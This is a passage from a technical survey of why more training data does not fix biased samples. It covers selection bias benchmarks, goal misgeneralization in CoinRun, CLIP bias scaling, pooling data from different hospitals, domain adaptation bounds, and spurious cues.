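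In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction to Heckman (1979), who formalised selection bias in econometrics, and to Zadrozny (2004) and Cortes and colleagues (2008), who studied it for learning algorithms. They write that importance weighting can correct the bias when selection depends only on the inputs, but that the biased sample does not identify the true relation when selection depends on the outcome or on the relation between input and outcome.

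Selection that depends only on the outcome is an intermediate case. It produces label shift, which analysts can correct for if they know how common each outcome is in the target population. They can sometimes estimate these proportions from unlabelled target cases. Either way, the correction needs information that the training sample does not contain.

The phrase "on the inputs alone" also refers only to recorded inputs. Suppose cautious people are more likely both to answer a survey and to be vaccinated, and the survey doesn't measure caution. Selection then depends on vaccination even among people of the same age, sex and education. The Indian telephone survey may have missed a variable like this. Analysts can rarely check whether selection depends only on recorded inputs, but the assumption becomes more plausible when they record more about each case, rather than more cases.

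### Tables selected to mislead

*INCONVENIENT* is a benchmark for the kind of selection that cannot be corrected. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues collected 200 tables of data on subjects such as house prices, wine quality and diabetes. In 80 of them the outcome to predict was a number, and in 120 it was a category. They set aside half of each table as a test set that represented the population, and drew about 15,500 skewed training sets from the other halves.

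To make a skewed set, they first fitted a linear model to the whole training half and chose one or more features to distort. The aim might be to exaggerate a feature's coefficient (by a factor of between 1.15 and 5), to shrink it, or to reverse its sign. They then gave each case a score for how strongly it would push the coefficient the desired way:

score = (actual outcome − predicted outcome) × feature value × desired direction

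The algorithm began with a fixed share of the cases, those with the highest scores, and refitted the model. If the coefficient had not moved far enough, the algorithm added the next-highest-scoring cases and refitted the model again. Because the score includes the actual outcome, weights based on the inputs cannot undo the selection. The selection also distorted the coefficients of features that were not chosen, which in the classification tables typically changed by about as much as their original size.

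The researchers trained seven methods for each type of task on both the skewed sets and representative data: three kinds of gradient-boosted decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), random forests, a small neural network, a regularised linear model, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for tabular prediction. In classification, skewed training lowered AUC by 0.18 to 0.24 on average, depending on the method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. For numerical outcomes, R², the share of variance that the model explains, fell by 0.35 to 0.45. It fell by 0.425 from 0.524 for ridge regression, the linear model, and by 0.386 from 0.472 for the neural network.

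The next table shows results from one of the harsher settings, where a feature closely related to the outcome had its sign reversed and selection began with a tenth of the available cases.

| Method | Measure | Representative training | Skewed training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | AUC, two classes | 0.863 | 0.648 | 0.215 |
| Random forest | AUC, two classes | 0.859 | 0.639 | 0.220 |
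| LightGBM | AUC, two classes | 0.862 | 0.624 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression | AUC, two classes | 0.851 | 0.530 | 0.320 |
| Neural network | AUC, two classes | 0.904 | 0.569 | 0.334 |
| Neural network | R² | 0.513 | 0.003 | 0.510 |
| Ridge regression | R² | 0.528 | −0.035 | 0.563 |
| XGBoost | R² | 0.774 | 0.053 | 0.721 |
| Random forest | R² | 0.763 | −0.005 | 0.768 |

A model that predicts the average every time gets an R² of zero, so these methods lost nearly all their predictive ability on the numerical tasks. The rows do not rank the methods fairly because the averages for different methods come from partly different sets.

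The losses are a poor guide to how much harm an ordinary convenience sample does. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues kept a skewed set only if it lowered AUC or R² by at least 0.1, and they dropped sets that did no more damage than a milder version, so a large average loss is partly a product of this filter. The skewed sets are also subsets of the representative ones and can be much smaller, so some of the loss may come from having fewer cases. Sets that began with a smaller share of the data did more damage, which could be due to stronger skew, smaller size or both.

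The benchmark is better evidence that a more capable method does not correct for the skew. Boosted trees and random forests were much better than ridge regression on representative data, but they also learned the distorted relation from the skewed data. Nothing in a skewed set showed that the relation was wrong. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues conclude that the correction has to come from outside the data, and propose that language models might supply it from what they have learned about subjects such as blood pressure and heart disease.

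The researchers did not test that proposal directly. The benchmark's full title refers to the generalisation of language models, but none of the methods that made predictions was a language model. TabPFN is pretrained, but it receives columns of numbers without any information about what they mean. In a side experiment, the researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, the coefficients from 300 skewed sets and asked which looked most suspicious. On average, its top five picks included 37.4% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guessing. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge, but the experiment did not show that using it this way would improve predictions on these tables.

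### A hundred thousand levels that fit two goals

Training data can also fit two relations equally well even when nobody selected cases by their outcome. A much-discussed example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. In each level, a character starts at the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so training data is practically unlimited.

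Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right. The two goals would also have earned equal rewards in a million more levels of the same kind.

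Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable to check which goal the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and sometimes ran right past it. Its small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

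When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 out of 100,000), agents became far more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. Going right and getting the coin earned different rewards only in those levels, so they contained all the information about which goal was correct. They also came from the target distribution, so the experiment doesn't show that adding more data from the same skewed source helps. It suggests that the number of examples that separate rival explanations can matter far more than the total number of examples.

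How different the extra cases need to be seems to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent could then cope with coins anywhere in a level. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region in the top right corner, and agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner still worked well in that game, though no longer perfectly.

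When the training data fit more than one rule equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left it unclear whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. When they then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Pretraining on data from the web

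A developer with a skewed sample can start from a model already trained on a much broader one. The best-known test case is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", so it can perform a new task without training examples for that task. This avoids the skew of a small task-specific dataset, but CLIP still inherits whatever skew the web has.

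Researchers soon came to regard the training data as the main reason for CLIP's robustness. *Data determines distributional robustness in contrastive language image pre-training (CLIP)*, a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, is about how the composition of the training data affects that robustness. In later work on DataComp, a benchmark for choosing training data, good filtering raised average accuracy more than dataset size alone did.

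The broadest evidence so far comes from Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public CLIP-type models, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, and worst-group accuracy on two tests with spurious cues. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities as blond or not, and the hardest group is usually blond men. In UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may both suggest the wrong answer.

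Training dataset size was the strongest predictor of worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. The correlations for parameter count were 0.48 and 0.05. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Larger versions gained 2.63 points on ImageNet on average, but their worst-group accuracy fell by 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 on UrbanCars.

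The −4.22 is weak evidence that larger models are worse. Of the 26 comparisons on UrbanCars, 12 favoured the larger model and 13 the smaller, and the differences were erratic. In one family, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% at the first increase in size, then rose to 50.4% at the next. It is safer to conclude that using a larger model did not reliably help on this test.

The correlation with dataset size has its own weakness, because the models trained on more data also differ in age, design and training method. The study comes closest to enlarging a sample from the same source with CommonPool, a series of unfiltered web datasets in four sizes. Each figure below is an average over the models trained on that pool.

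| CommonPool samples | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

Up to a billion samples, more web data was associated with much better results on UrbanCars. The next twelvefold increase added about 21 points on ImageNet and 29 on CelebA, but nothing on UrbanCars. The averages do not control for model design, so these results are only suggestive. They are consistent with the idea that a larger sample helps as long as it adds scarce combinations, such as country cars on city streets, and may stop helping while ordinary accuracy is still rising.

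Among the other web datasets in the study, more data did not consistently improve worst-group accuracy either. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, and both are loosely filtered. Models trained on LAION-2B averaged about 4 points higher on ImageNet. Their worst-group accuracy averaged about 2 points higher on UrbanCars but 3 points lower on CelebA, and both differences are small compared with the variation between models trained on the same dataset. CommonCrawl-2.5B is larger still, but its models averaged only 54.1% on UrbanCars, 6 points below those trained on LAION-400M.

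Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on curation. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, nearly 25 points more than those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, and they attribute the gap to curation alone. That is hard to accept because DFN-2B, another curated dataset of similar size, averaged 62.8%, and MetaCLIP2-2.5B, also curated, averaged 49.7%, below the uncurated data. DFNDR-2B had also gone through an additional step called dataset reinforcement, and the averages cover different model designs. Curation can probably help a great deal, but the benefit seems to depend on what the curators select for.

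## Adding data from another source

Cases from a new source reduce chance error, but they also pull the model towards the population they came from. For a simple average, a short calculation shows which effect is larger.

### Pooling two sources in one average

Suppose an analyst wants the average of some quantity in a target population and has n cases from it, with variance σ². Another source offers m cases with the same variance, but its average is higher by δ. If the analyst pools everything, the foreign cases make up a share m/(n+m) of the data, so the pooled average is too high by that share of δ:

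expected squared error = σ²/(n+m) + (mδ/(n+m))²

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Using the target cases alone would give an error of σ²/n, so pooling does harm when

(mδ/(n+m))² > σ²/n − σ²/(n+m) = σ²m / (n(n+m))

Multiplying both sides by (n+m)²/m² leaves

δ² > σ²(1/n + 1/m)

The table works this out for 100 target cases, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.15.

| Foreign cases | Variance | Bias² | Expected squared error |
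|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 30 | 0.0077 | 0.0012 | 0.0089 |
| 80 | 0.0056 | 0.0044 | 0.0100 |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 0.0127 | 0.0152 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0186 | 0.0195 |

The error is lowest at about 29 foreign cases, 11% below its starting value. At 80 it is back to its starting value, and as more are added it approaches δ², or 0.0225. The first few foreign cases help because bias adds to the error in proportion to the square of their share, which is tiny at first, while the variance falls immediately.

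If δ is smaller than σ/√n, which is 0.1 here, no number of foreign cases can make the pooled average worse than the average of the target cases alone. With 10,000 target cases that limit falls to 0.01, so a source that helps a small project can harm a larger one.

The expression σ²(1/n + 1/m) is also the variance of the observed difference between the two averages. Pooling therefore starts to do harm when the true offset exceeds one standard error of that difference, but a conventional significance test requires an observed difference of about two standard errors. When the true offset is one standard error, the test detects it only about 17% of the time. An analyst who pools two sources because their averages "do not differ significantly" may well make the estimate worse.

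### The same curve in classifiers

The same formula applies to the toy classifier from the first section, which puts its threshold midway between the averages of healthy and ill patients. De Silva and colleagues derived the classifier's error when n patients come from the target population and m from a source whose measurements are all shifted by the same amount. Their main example has 100 target patients and a shift of 0.16 standard deviations.

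The effect on diagnosis is tiny. By their formula, the classifier gets 30.94% of target patients wrong with no foreign cases, 30.93% with 28 foreign cases and 31.08% with an unlimited number. Compared with using no foreign cases, that is about one fewer error per 10,000 patients with 28 cases and about 14 more with an unlimited number. The squared error of the threshold changes much more, falling by about a tenth and then rising to two and a half times its starting value. But even the best possible threshold gets 30.85% of patients wrong, so improving the threshold could only slightly reduce errors.

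De Silva and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in neural networks, using small sets of target images and growing numbers of foreign ones. In one series, the network had to tell birds from cats, and the foreign images were birds and cats rotated by a fixed angle. Images with small rotations helped however many were added. With rotations of 60° or 135°, error fell and then rose as foreign images were added, and was higher with 20 foreign images per target image than with fewer. Similarly, when the images were of frogs and horses and the foreign ones were blurred, lightly blurred images helped, but heavily blurred ones helped only in small numbers.

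Further experiments used standard image collections that show the same objects in several styles. In one, the target data were ten photographs each of dogs, elephants and horses. Adding sketches of these animals lowered the error on photographs at first, but adding more raised it. Images from ImageNet, by contrast, steadily reduced the error on CIFAR-10, another object-recognition dataset, though more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 images did.

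The conditions in these experiments were unusually favourable to the phenomenon. Several used only 10 or 25 target images per class, so the variance was large and a few extra images could reduce it. With more target images at the start, the initial dip in error became shallower or vanished, and in some cases foreign images raised the error from the start. Some of the pairings were also artificial. One gave foreign images of ships and trucks the same two labels as the birds and cats.

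De Silva and colleagues used that pairing for a severe test of the usual remedies. They pretrained a network on 14,000 images of birds and cats, then trained it further on 100 target images mixed with images of ships and trucks. Pretraining lowered the error overall, but the error still rose as they added more ships and trucks. The same happened when they artificially varied the training images, and when they tuned the network's settings on a validation set containing only target images.

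### When the target is missing from the mixture

A developer may have to pool several sources without any cases from the target. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Data Mixture in Training Un-assures Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using the same threshold classifier. They trained it on equal numbers of cases from two sources, one shifted by 1.2 standard deviations from the other, and tested it on a third.

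With enough data the threshold settles halfway between the two sources, at a shift of 0.6. It works well for a target shifted by 0.4 or 0.6 and badly for one shifted by 1.6. In every case the error falls as the training set grows, then levels off at a value determined by the target's distance from that halfway point.

In neural networks, error sometimes rose with more data instead of levelling off. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on bird and cat images that were either upright or rotated by 60°, then tested them on other angles. For small rotations, error fell as the training set grew. For large rotations, it was non-monotonic and stayed fairly high even with much more data. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, saying the networks learned patterns specific to the two training angles. The linear example cannot produce such a rise, so only the experiments support that explanation.

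They conclude that performance is safe only inside the "convex hull" of the training sources, roughly the region covered by blends of them. This explains why, after training at 0° and 60°, a 30° rotation should be easier than a 150° one. The idea is harder to apply to hospitals, because nobody has a list of the relevant dimensions.

### Weighting sources by their origin

If the analyst knows which cases are foreign, pooling them on equal terms is unnecessary. Suppose the analyst averages each source separately and gives the foreign average a weight w and the target average the rest. The expected squared error is then

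(1−w)² · σ²/n + w² · (σ²/m + δ²)

and the weight that minimises it is

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/m + δ²)

With 100 target and 1,000 foreign cases, the best weight for the foreign cases is 0.30, which gives an error of 0.0070. Simple pooling gives them a weight of 0.91 and an error of 0.0195. With the best weight, adding foreign cases always helps, but each one helps less than the last. Even an unlimited number would reduce the error no more than σ²/δ² additional target cases would, which is 44 in this example.

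The formula requires the size of δ but not its sign. (An analyst who knew both could subtract the offset.) A rough guess at the size is often good enough. The weight of 0.30, chosen for an offset of 0.15, still works better than using the target cases alone until the real offset reaches about 0.24, after which it works worse.

De Silva and colleagues applied the same idea to networks by minimising

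α × (average loss on target cases) + (1−α) × (average loss on foreign cases)

Tuning α removed the rise in error on the pairs tested. For very different sources, the best α was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even data from those sources had some value. An α of one half was enough to turn the rising error curve into a falling one on the animal photographs, but not on the CIFAR-10 pairs.

There was some reason to expect weighting to fail, because a large network can fit every training case, and if the loss is zero on both sources, changing α makes no difference. De Silva and colleagues suggest that weights matter in practice because the loss gets close to zero without reaching it. When foreign cases greatly outnumber target cases, a small random batch may contain almost no target cases, so they also had to fix the target's share of each batch, which they set at a half or three quarters.

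De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of safety depends on two things developers often lack: a reliable record of where each case came from, and a set of target cases, held back from training, on which to choose α. A developer who chooses α on the mixed data will tend to choose the value that suits the mixture.

### The Ben-David bound

For classifiers in general there is no exact formula like the one for averages, but there is an upper limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for training on a weighted mixture of two sources. For simple pooling, it says that with high probability

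target error ≤ best possible target error + K/√(n+m) + (m/(n+m)) × (d + 2λ)

The "best possible" error is that of the best classifier the method could have chosen. K depends on the method's flexibility and the desired confidence level, and it grows very slowly with the number of cases. As with the average, one term shrinks as the total number of cases grows, and another rises with the share of foreign cases.

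The quantity d measures how much the inputs differ between the two sources. Any two classifiers disagree on some share of the target cases and some share of the foreign cases, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares. An analyst can estimate it without labels, from how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart. The quantity λ measures how well a single classifier can fit both sources. It is the lowest sum of target error and foreign-source error that any one classifier can achieve.

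λ can be large even when d is tiny, and estimating it requires labelled cases from the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the foreign source and are all labelled 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and are all labelled 1. A classifier that divides the line at a single threshold can barely tell the two sets of inputs apart. Covariate shift technically holds, because no input occurs in both sets. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the foreign source is wrong on nearly every target case.

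The example is contrived, but it supports a general proof. Without labelled target cases, no algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift and a small d alone, or from covariate shift and a small λ alone. Reweighting the foreign cases to resemble the target does not provide a guarantee either, since it can greatly improve results on one task and greatly worsen them on another with the same training data. A common deep learning approach trains a network to represent both sources alike, which in effect makes d small. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the two representations match and the classifier does well on the foreign source but still fails on the target.

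The bound is also very loose. For the toy classifier with 100 target cases and no foreign ones, K/√n is about 2.2 at 95% confidence, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. K/√n falls below 0.1 only with around 94,000 cases. De Silva and colleagues plotted the whole bound for their example and found that it did not reproduce the dip in the true error.

The bound can also be misleading about weighting, for a related reason. Its penalty for foreign data is proportional to their weight, so once there are enough target cases, minimising the bound means ignoring the foreign ones. In the exact calculation for an average, the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so a small weight on the foreign cases always helps. The experiments are consistent with the exact calculation, since the best α never quite reached 1.

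### When the hospital becomes a cue

The harm described so far comes from the added cases shifting the fitted rule towards their own population. Pooling data from different hospitals can also lead the model to use the hospital as a spurious cue.

In the shadow example from the first section, suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever the disease is more likely than not. If the model is trained only on data from Mount Sinai, it diagnoses pneumonia in everyone with a shadow. At both hospitals, it correctly diagnoses the 80% of ill patients who have the shadow and clears the 90% of healthy patients who do not.

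Now suppose the model trains on both hospitals and can recognise which one an image came from. Pneumonia is so rare at the NIH (1.2% of images) that even a patient with the shadow is probably healthy, so the model never diagnoses it there. Its accuracy on NIH patients rises from 90% to 98.8%, but it misses every NIH patient who has pneumonia, so worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to zero.

The pooled model is more accurate on average at these two hospitals, and using the hospital as a clue becomes a mistake only when the link between hospital and disease changes. If a new clinic had Mount Sinai's prevalence (34.2%) but the NIH's type of scanner, the pooled model might treat its images as NIH images and classify 66% of its patients correctly. The model trained on Mount Sinai alone would classify 87% of them correctly.

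Compton and colleagues tested how often pooling lowers worst-group accuracy, using four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR (243,000 images), CheXpert (192,000), the NIH's collection (113,000) and PadChest (100,000). Disease rates vary widely between them. Oedema, for example, appears in 26% of CheXpert's images and 1.2% of PadChest's, so CheXpert would supply about 98% of the oedema cases if the two were pooled.

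For each of nine labels, the researchers trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on those images plus images from a second hospital, then tested both networks on images from both hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with the pooled set cut to the size of the original, which separates the effect of composition from that of size. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of settings, so changing the mixture without adding cases was about as likely to hurt as to help. The extra cases made a drop in accuracy only slightly less likely.

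Several findings suggest that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The images contain traces of the hospital they came from, and a separate network could tell MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from those in the other two collections almost perfectly using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 settings where pooling did harm, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone (ill patients at hospitals where the disease is common and healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare) and fell for the others.

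The effect of pooling also depended on the disease. Pooling almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the network more likely to rely on signs of which hospital an image came from. For most diseases, pooling did more damage when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original.

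That last pattern could also have arisen because adding a hospital where a disease is rare lowers the disease's prevalence in the whole training set. This might make a network less likely to diagnose it at any hospital, even if the network cannot tell which hospital a patient came from. Worst-group accuracy is very sensitive to this effect. Its median was only 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia, so many of these networks were already missing most of the patients in some group.

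### Balancing the hospitals

If the cue exists because disease rates differ, making the rates equal should remove it. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm. In 33 of those, it also beat training on the single hospital, but in the rest a developer would still have done better without the second source.

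Balancing throws data away, and it made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where plain pooling had helped. Across all settings, the balanced pair did worse than the single hospital 27% of the time, compared with 43% for plain pooling. With the size of the training set held constant, the figure for balanced pairs fell to 16%. Balancing helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were far apart.

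These results are stronger evidence that balancing helps than they are for the explanation of why it helps. Discarding healthy patients removes the link between hospital and disease, but it also raises the overall prevalence, so the improvement could come from either change. Balancing also doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore the hospital. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that hospital and disease can still be related among similar-looking images, even after overall disease rates have been matched across hospitals.

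### Choosing which hospitals to add

A developer with several possible data sources wants to know which ones will help before training on them. Shen and colleagues studied this with records from 12 American hospitals, using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict which patients would die. They trained on 1,500 patients from each hospital and tested on 400.

The effect of adding a hospital's data depended heavily on the pairing of source and target hospitals. For a logistic regression model, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Sources that worked well alone for a given target also tended to be good additions, with a correlation of 0.47.

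Differences in patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates, did not correlate significantly with how well a model transferred from one hospital to another. A better predictor came from training a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's patients from the target's, and measuring how confidently it identified the candidate's. This is similar to estimating d in the Ben-David bound. The more confidently the classifier identified the candidate's patients, the worse the candidate's data tended to work for the target, but the correlation was only −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation.

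The researchers then used the score to choose three hospitals whose data to add. Training on hospital 199's own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the hospitals left it unchanged. The results are in the expected order, but most of these hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, so a test set of 400 contains only 20 to 40 deaths. With so few deaths, differences of one or two hundredths in AUC are weak evidence.

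The effect of adding data also depended on the model. At hospital 443, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network. A better AUC did not guarantee better results for every group of patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 0.583 to 0.833, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues suspect that the drop is due to small samples, which could also explain the rise.

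### Using biased images only where the bias is small

Choosing or weighting whole sources is crude when a source is reliable in only some respects. A blurred photograph, for example, shows a dog's shape well but its fur poorly. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) makes use of such partly reliable data in diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, a network receives images with different amounts of noise added and learns to recover the originals. It learns overall composition from images with heavy noise and fine detail from those with light noise.

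Adding noise to a sharp image and a blurred one makes them harder to tell apart, because the noise hides the details that differ. Daras and colleagues prove that the distance between any two distributions of images, after adding noise with standard deviation s, is at most D/(2s) times the original distance, where D is the greatest distance between any two images. Their upper bound on the bias from poor images therefore halves when s doubles.

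A developer cannot use the proof to work out how much noise is enough, because the main term for sampling error in the bound shrinks at the same rate. The method instead finds the level empirically, by training a classifier to distinguish good images from poor ones at every noise level. Each poor image is used in training only at levels where the classifier is close to guessing. The poor images reduce variance at those levels while adding little bias, and the model learns the rest of the task from good images alone.

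In one experiment, the researchers blurred 90% of the images in CIFAR-10. They measured quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Training on only the sharp images gave an FID of 8.79. Using every image at every noise level improved this to 2.47 when the blur was mildest but worsened it to 45.32 when the blur was strongest, roughly as the pooling formula would predict for a small and a large offset. At the strongest blur, using the blurred images only at high noise levels gave 6.16, better than leaving them out or using them at every noise level.

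The method can also use images of the wrong subject to teach fine detail. At low noise levels the network needs only a small patch of an image, and a patch of cat fur can look just like dog fur. When only a tenth of a set of dog pictures was used for training, adding cat pictures at suitably low noise levels improved the FID from 12.08 to 8.92. Adding abstract patterns generated by computer programs instead improved it to 10.98.

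Gains on ordinary datasets were smaller. For the largest ImageNet model, using both parts of the method improved the FID against unseen test images from 2.88 to 2.78. For a text-to-image model, the researchers used 10.7 million images from an outdated generator only at high noise levels, which improved the FID from 12.37 to 10.61. Training on all the images and then finishing with only the best ones did slightly better, at 10.27, but produced less varied pictures.

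The approach suits blur and compression because noise hides fine detail first. Wrong colours, low contrast and fog affect the whole image and stay visible until the noise is heavy enough to hide most of what a model could learn from the image. The developer also needs some images known to be good and some known to be poor to train the classifier. For ImageNet, Daras and colleagues used an automatic quality score to obtain these sets, and the results depend on how well such a score separates good images from poor ones.

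## How misleading cues gain influence as the training sample grows

Adding cases from the same source keeps the mixture the same, but it can change the fitted model. A larger sample makes it possible to detect weaker patterns, some of which may hold only in the sample.

### A cue too weak for a small sample to reveal

Suppose half the patients in a sample are ill, and an incidental mark on their X-rays has a correlation of 0.02 with the diagnosis. The mark then agrees with the diagnosis 51% of the time. In a sample of n cases, an irrelevant feature typically has a chance correlation of about 1/√n. At 500 cases that is 0.045, more than twice the real correlation, so the cue is hard to distinguish from chance. The real correlation reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors at (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 9,600 cases. At a million cases it is 20 standard errors from zero.

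If the correlation reverses in the target population, a model that learned the cue does worse there than one that ignored it. One cue this weak does little damage, since even the accuracy of a model relying on it alone would fall only from 51% to 49%. But an image or a page of text may contain many weak cues. Suppose an image contains 1,000 independent cues, each with a correlation of 0.02, and one genuine sign of disease that alone gives the right diagnosis 84% of the time.

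The table shows the approximate accuracy of two learners, both of which give the genuine sign the correct weight from the start. The selective learner uses a cue only if its observed correlation is at least four standard errors from zero. A threshold of 1.96 would let in about 50 of every 1,000 irrelevant features. The other uses every cue, weighted by its observed correlation.

| Training cases | Selective, same source | Selective, cues reversed | Uses all cues, same source | Uses all cues, cues reversed |
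|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84% | 84% | 78% | 63% |
| 9,600 | 84% | 83% | 87% | 69% |
| 40,000 | 86% | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 69% | 88% | 69% |

As the sample grows, the selective learner improves on new cases from the same source but gets worse on the target. The learner that uses every cue improves on both, because its weights for all 1,000 cues are badly estimated at 500 cases and more data reduces that noise. In this example, a larger sample therefore does harm only if the learner ignored the cues when the sample was small. Learners that penalise large weights or stop training early may behave somewhat like the selective one.

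### Geometric skew

Models often rely on a cue even when they don't need it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which a genuine feature, such as an animal's shape, determines the label perfectly. In these tasks, a cue with two values, such as a background of grass or sand, also agrees with the label in most training cases. The researchers identified two mechanisms, geometric skew and statistical skew, that lead a model to use the cue anyway.

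Geometric skew affects classifiers that fit every training case using the smallest possible weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, whose sign gives the predicted label. Of the linear classifiers that give every training case a score with the right sign and a size of at least 1, the max-margin classifier is the one whose weight vector has the smallest norm (length). Under some conditions, training by gradient descent converges to it.

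In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the required norm grew with the number of training cases. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain more awkward cases. Let N_all be the norm needed to fit all the animals by shape, and N_min the norm needed to fit only the minority, the cows on sand and the camels on grass. If N_min is much smaller, there is a cheaper solution. The classifier can put some weight on the background, which takes care of the majority, and use shape mainly to fit the minority. With the background coded as +1 or −1, the weight w that it receives satisfies

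1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ w ≤ N_all/N_min − 1

Suppose that the norm grows as the square root of the number of cases and that the sample contains 1,000 minority cases. The lower limit on w is then 0 with 16,000 cases in total, 0.37 with 100,000, and 0.8 with 10 million. Reversing the background lowers a majority case's score by 2w, so once w exceeds 0.5, majority cases that only just met the required score are misclassified.

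In that calculation, only the majority group grew. If both groups grow tenfold, the ratio of the norms and the limits on w stay the same. If the norm grew more slowly, say with the logarithm of the sample size, the ratio would approach 1 and the classifier would rely less on the background. Geometric skew therefore explains the harm from adding only majority cases better than it explains harm from drawing a larger sample from the same source.

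A neural network can rely on a misleading cue that isn't obvious to people. In one experiment, the researchers tinted most training pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of species. When they tinted all the test pictures green, the network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a subtle relation between species and the difference between two colour channels.

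### Statistical skew

Some datasets have no geometric skew. If all cows share exactly one shape and all camels share another, the minority is no easier to fit than the whole sample, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But gradient descent approaches that classifier so slowly that in practice training stops while the model still uses the background.

The reason lies in the early updates. At the start of training, every case has about the same loss and so has about the same influence on the weights. If the cue agrees with the label in a share p of the cases, its weight grows in proportion to p − (1−p), or 2p − 1. As the model comes to fit the cases well, the updates become tiny, and removing the weight on the cue takes a very long time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after training for a time t, the cue's contribution to the score, relative to that of the genuine feature,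 is at most on the order of

ln(p/(1−p)) / ln t

The lower limit also shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand therefore only halves both limits. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles the upper limit.

The formula does not depend on the number of cases, so a sample ten times as large with the same p gives the same average update and leaves this mechanism equally strong. Adding only majority cases, however, raises p.

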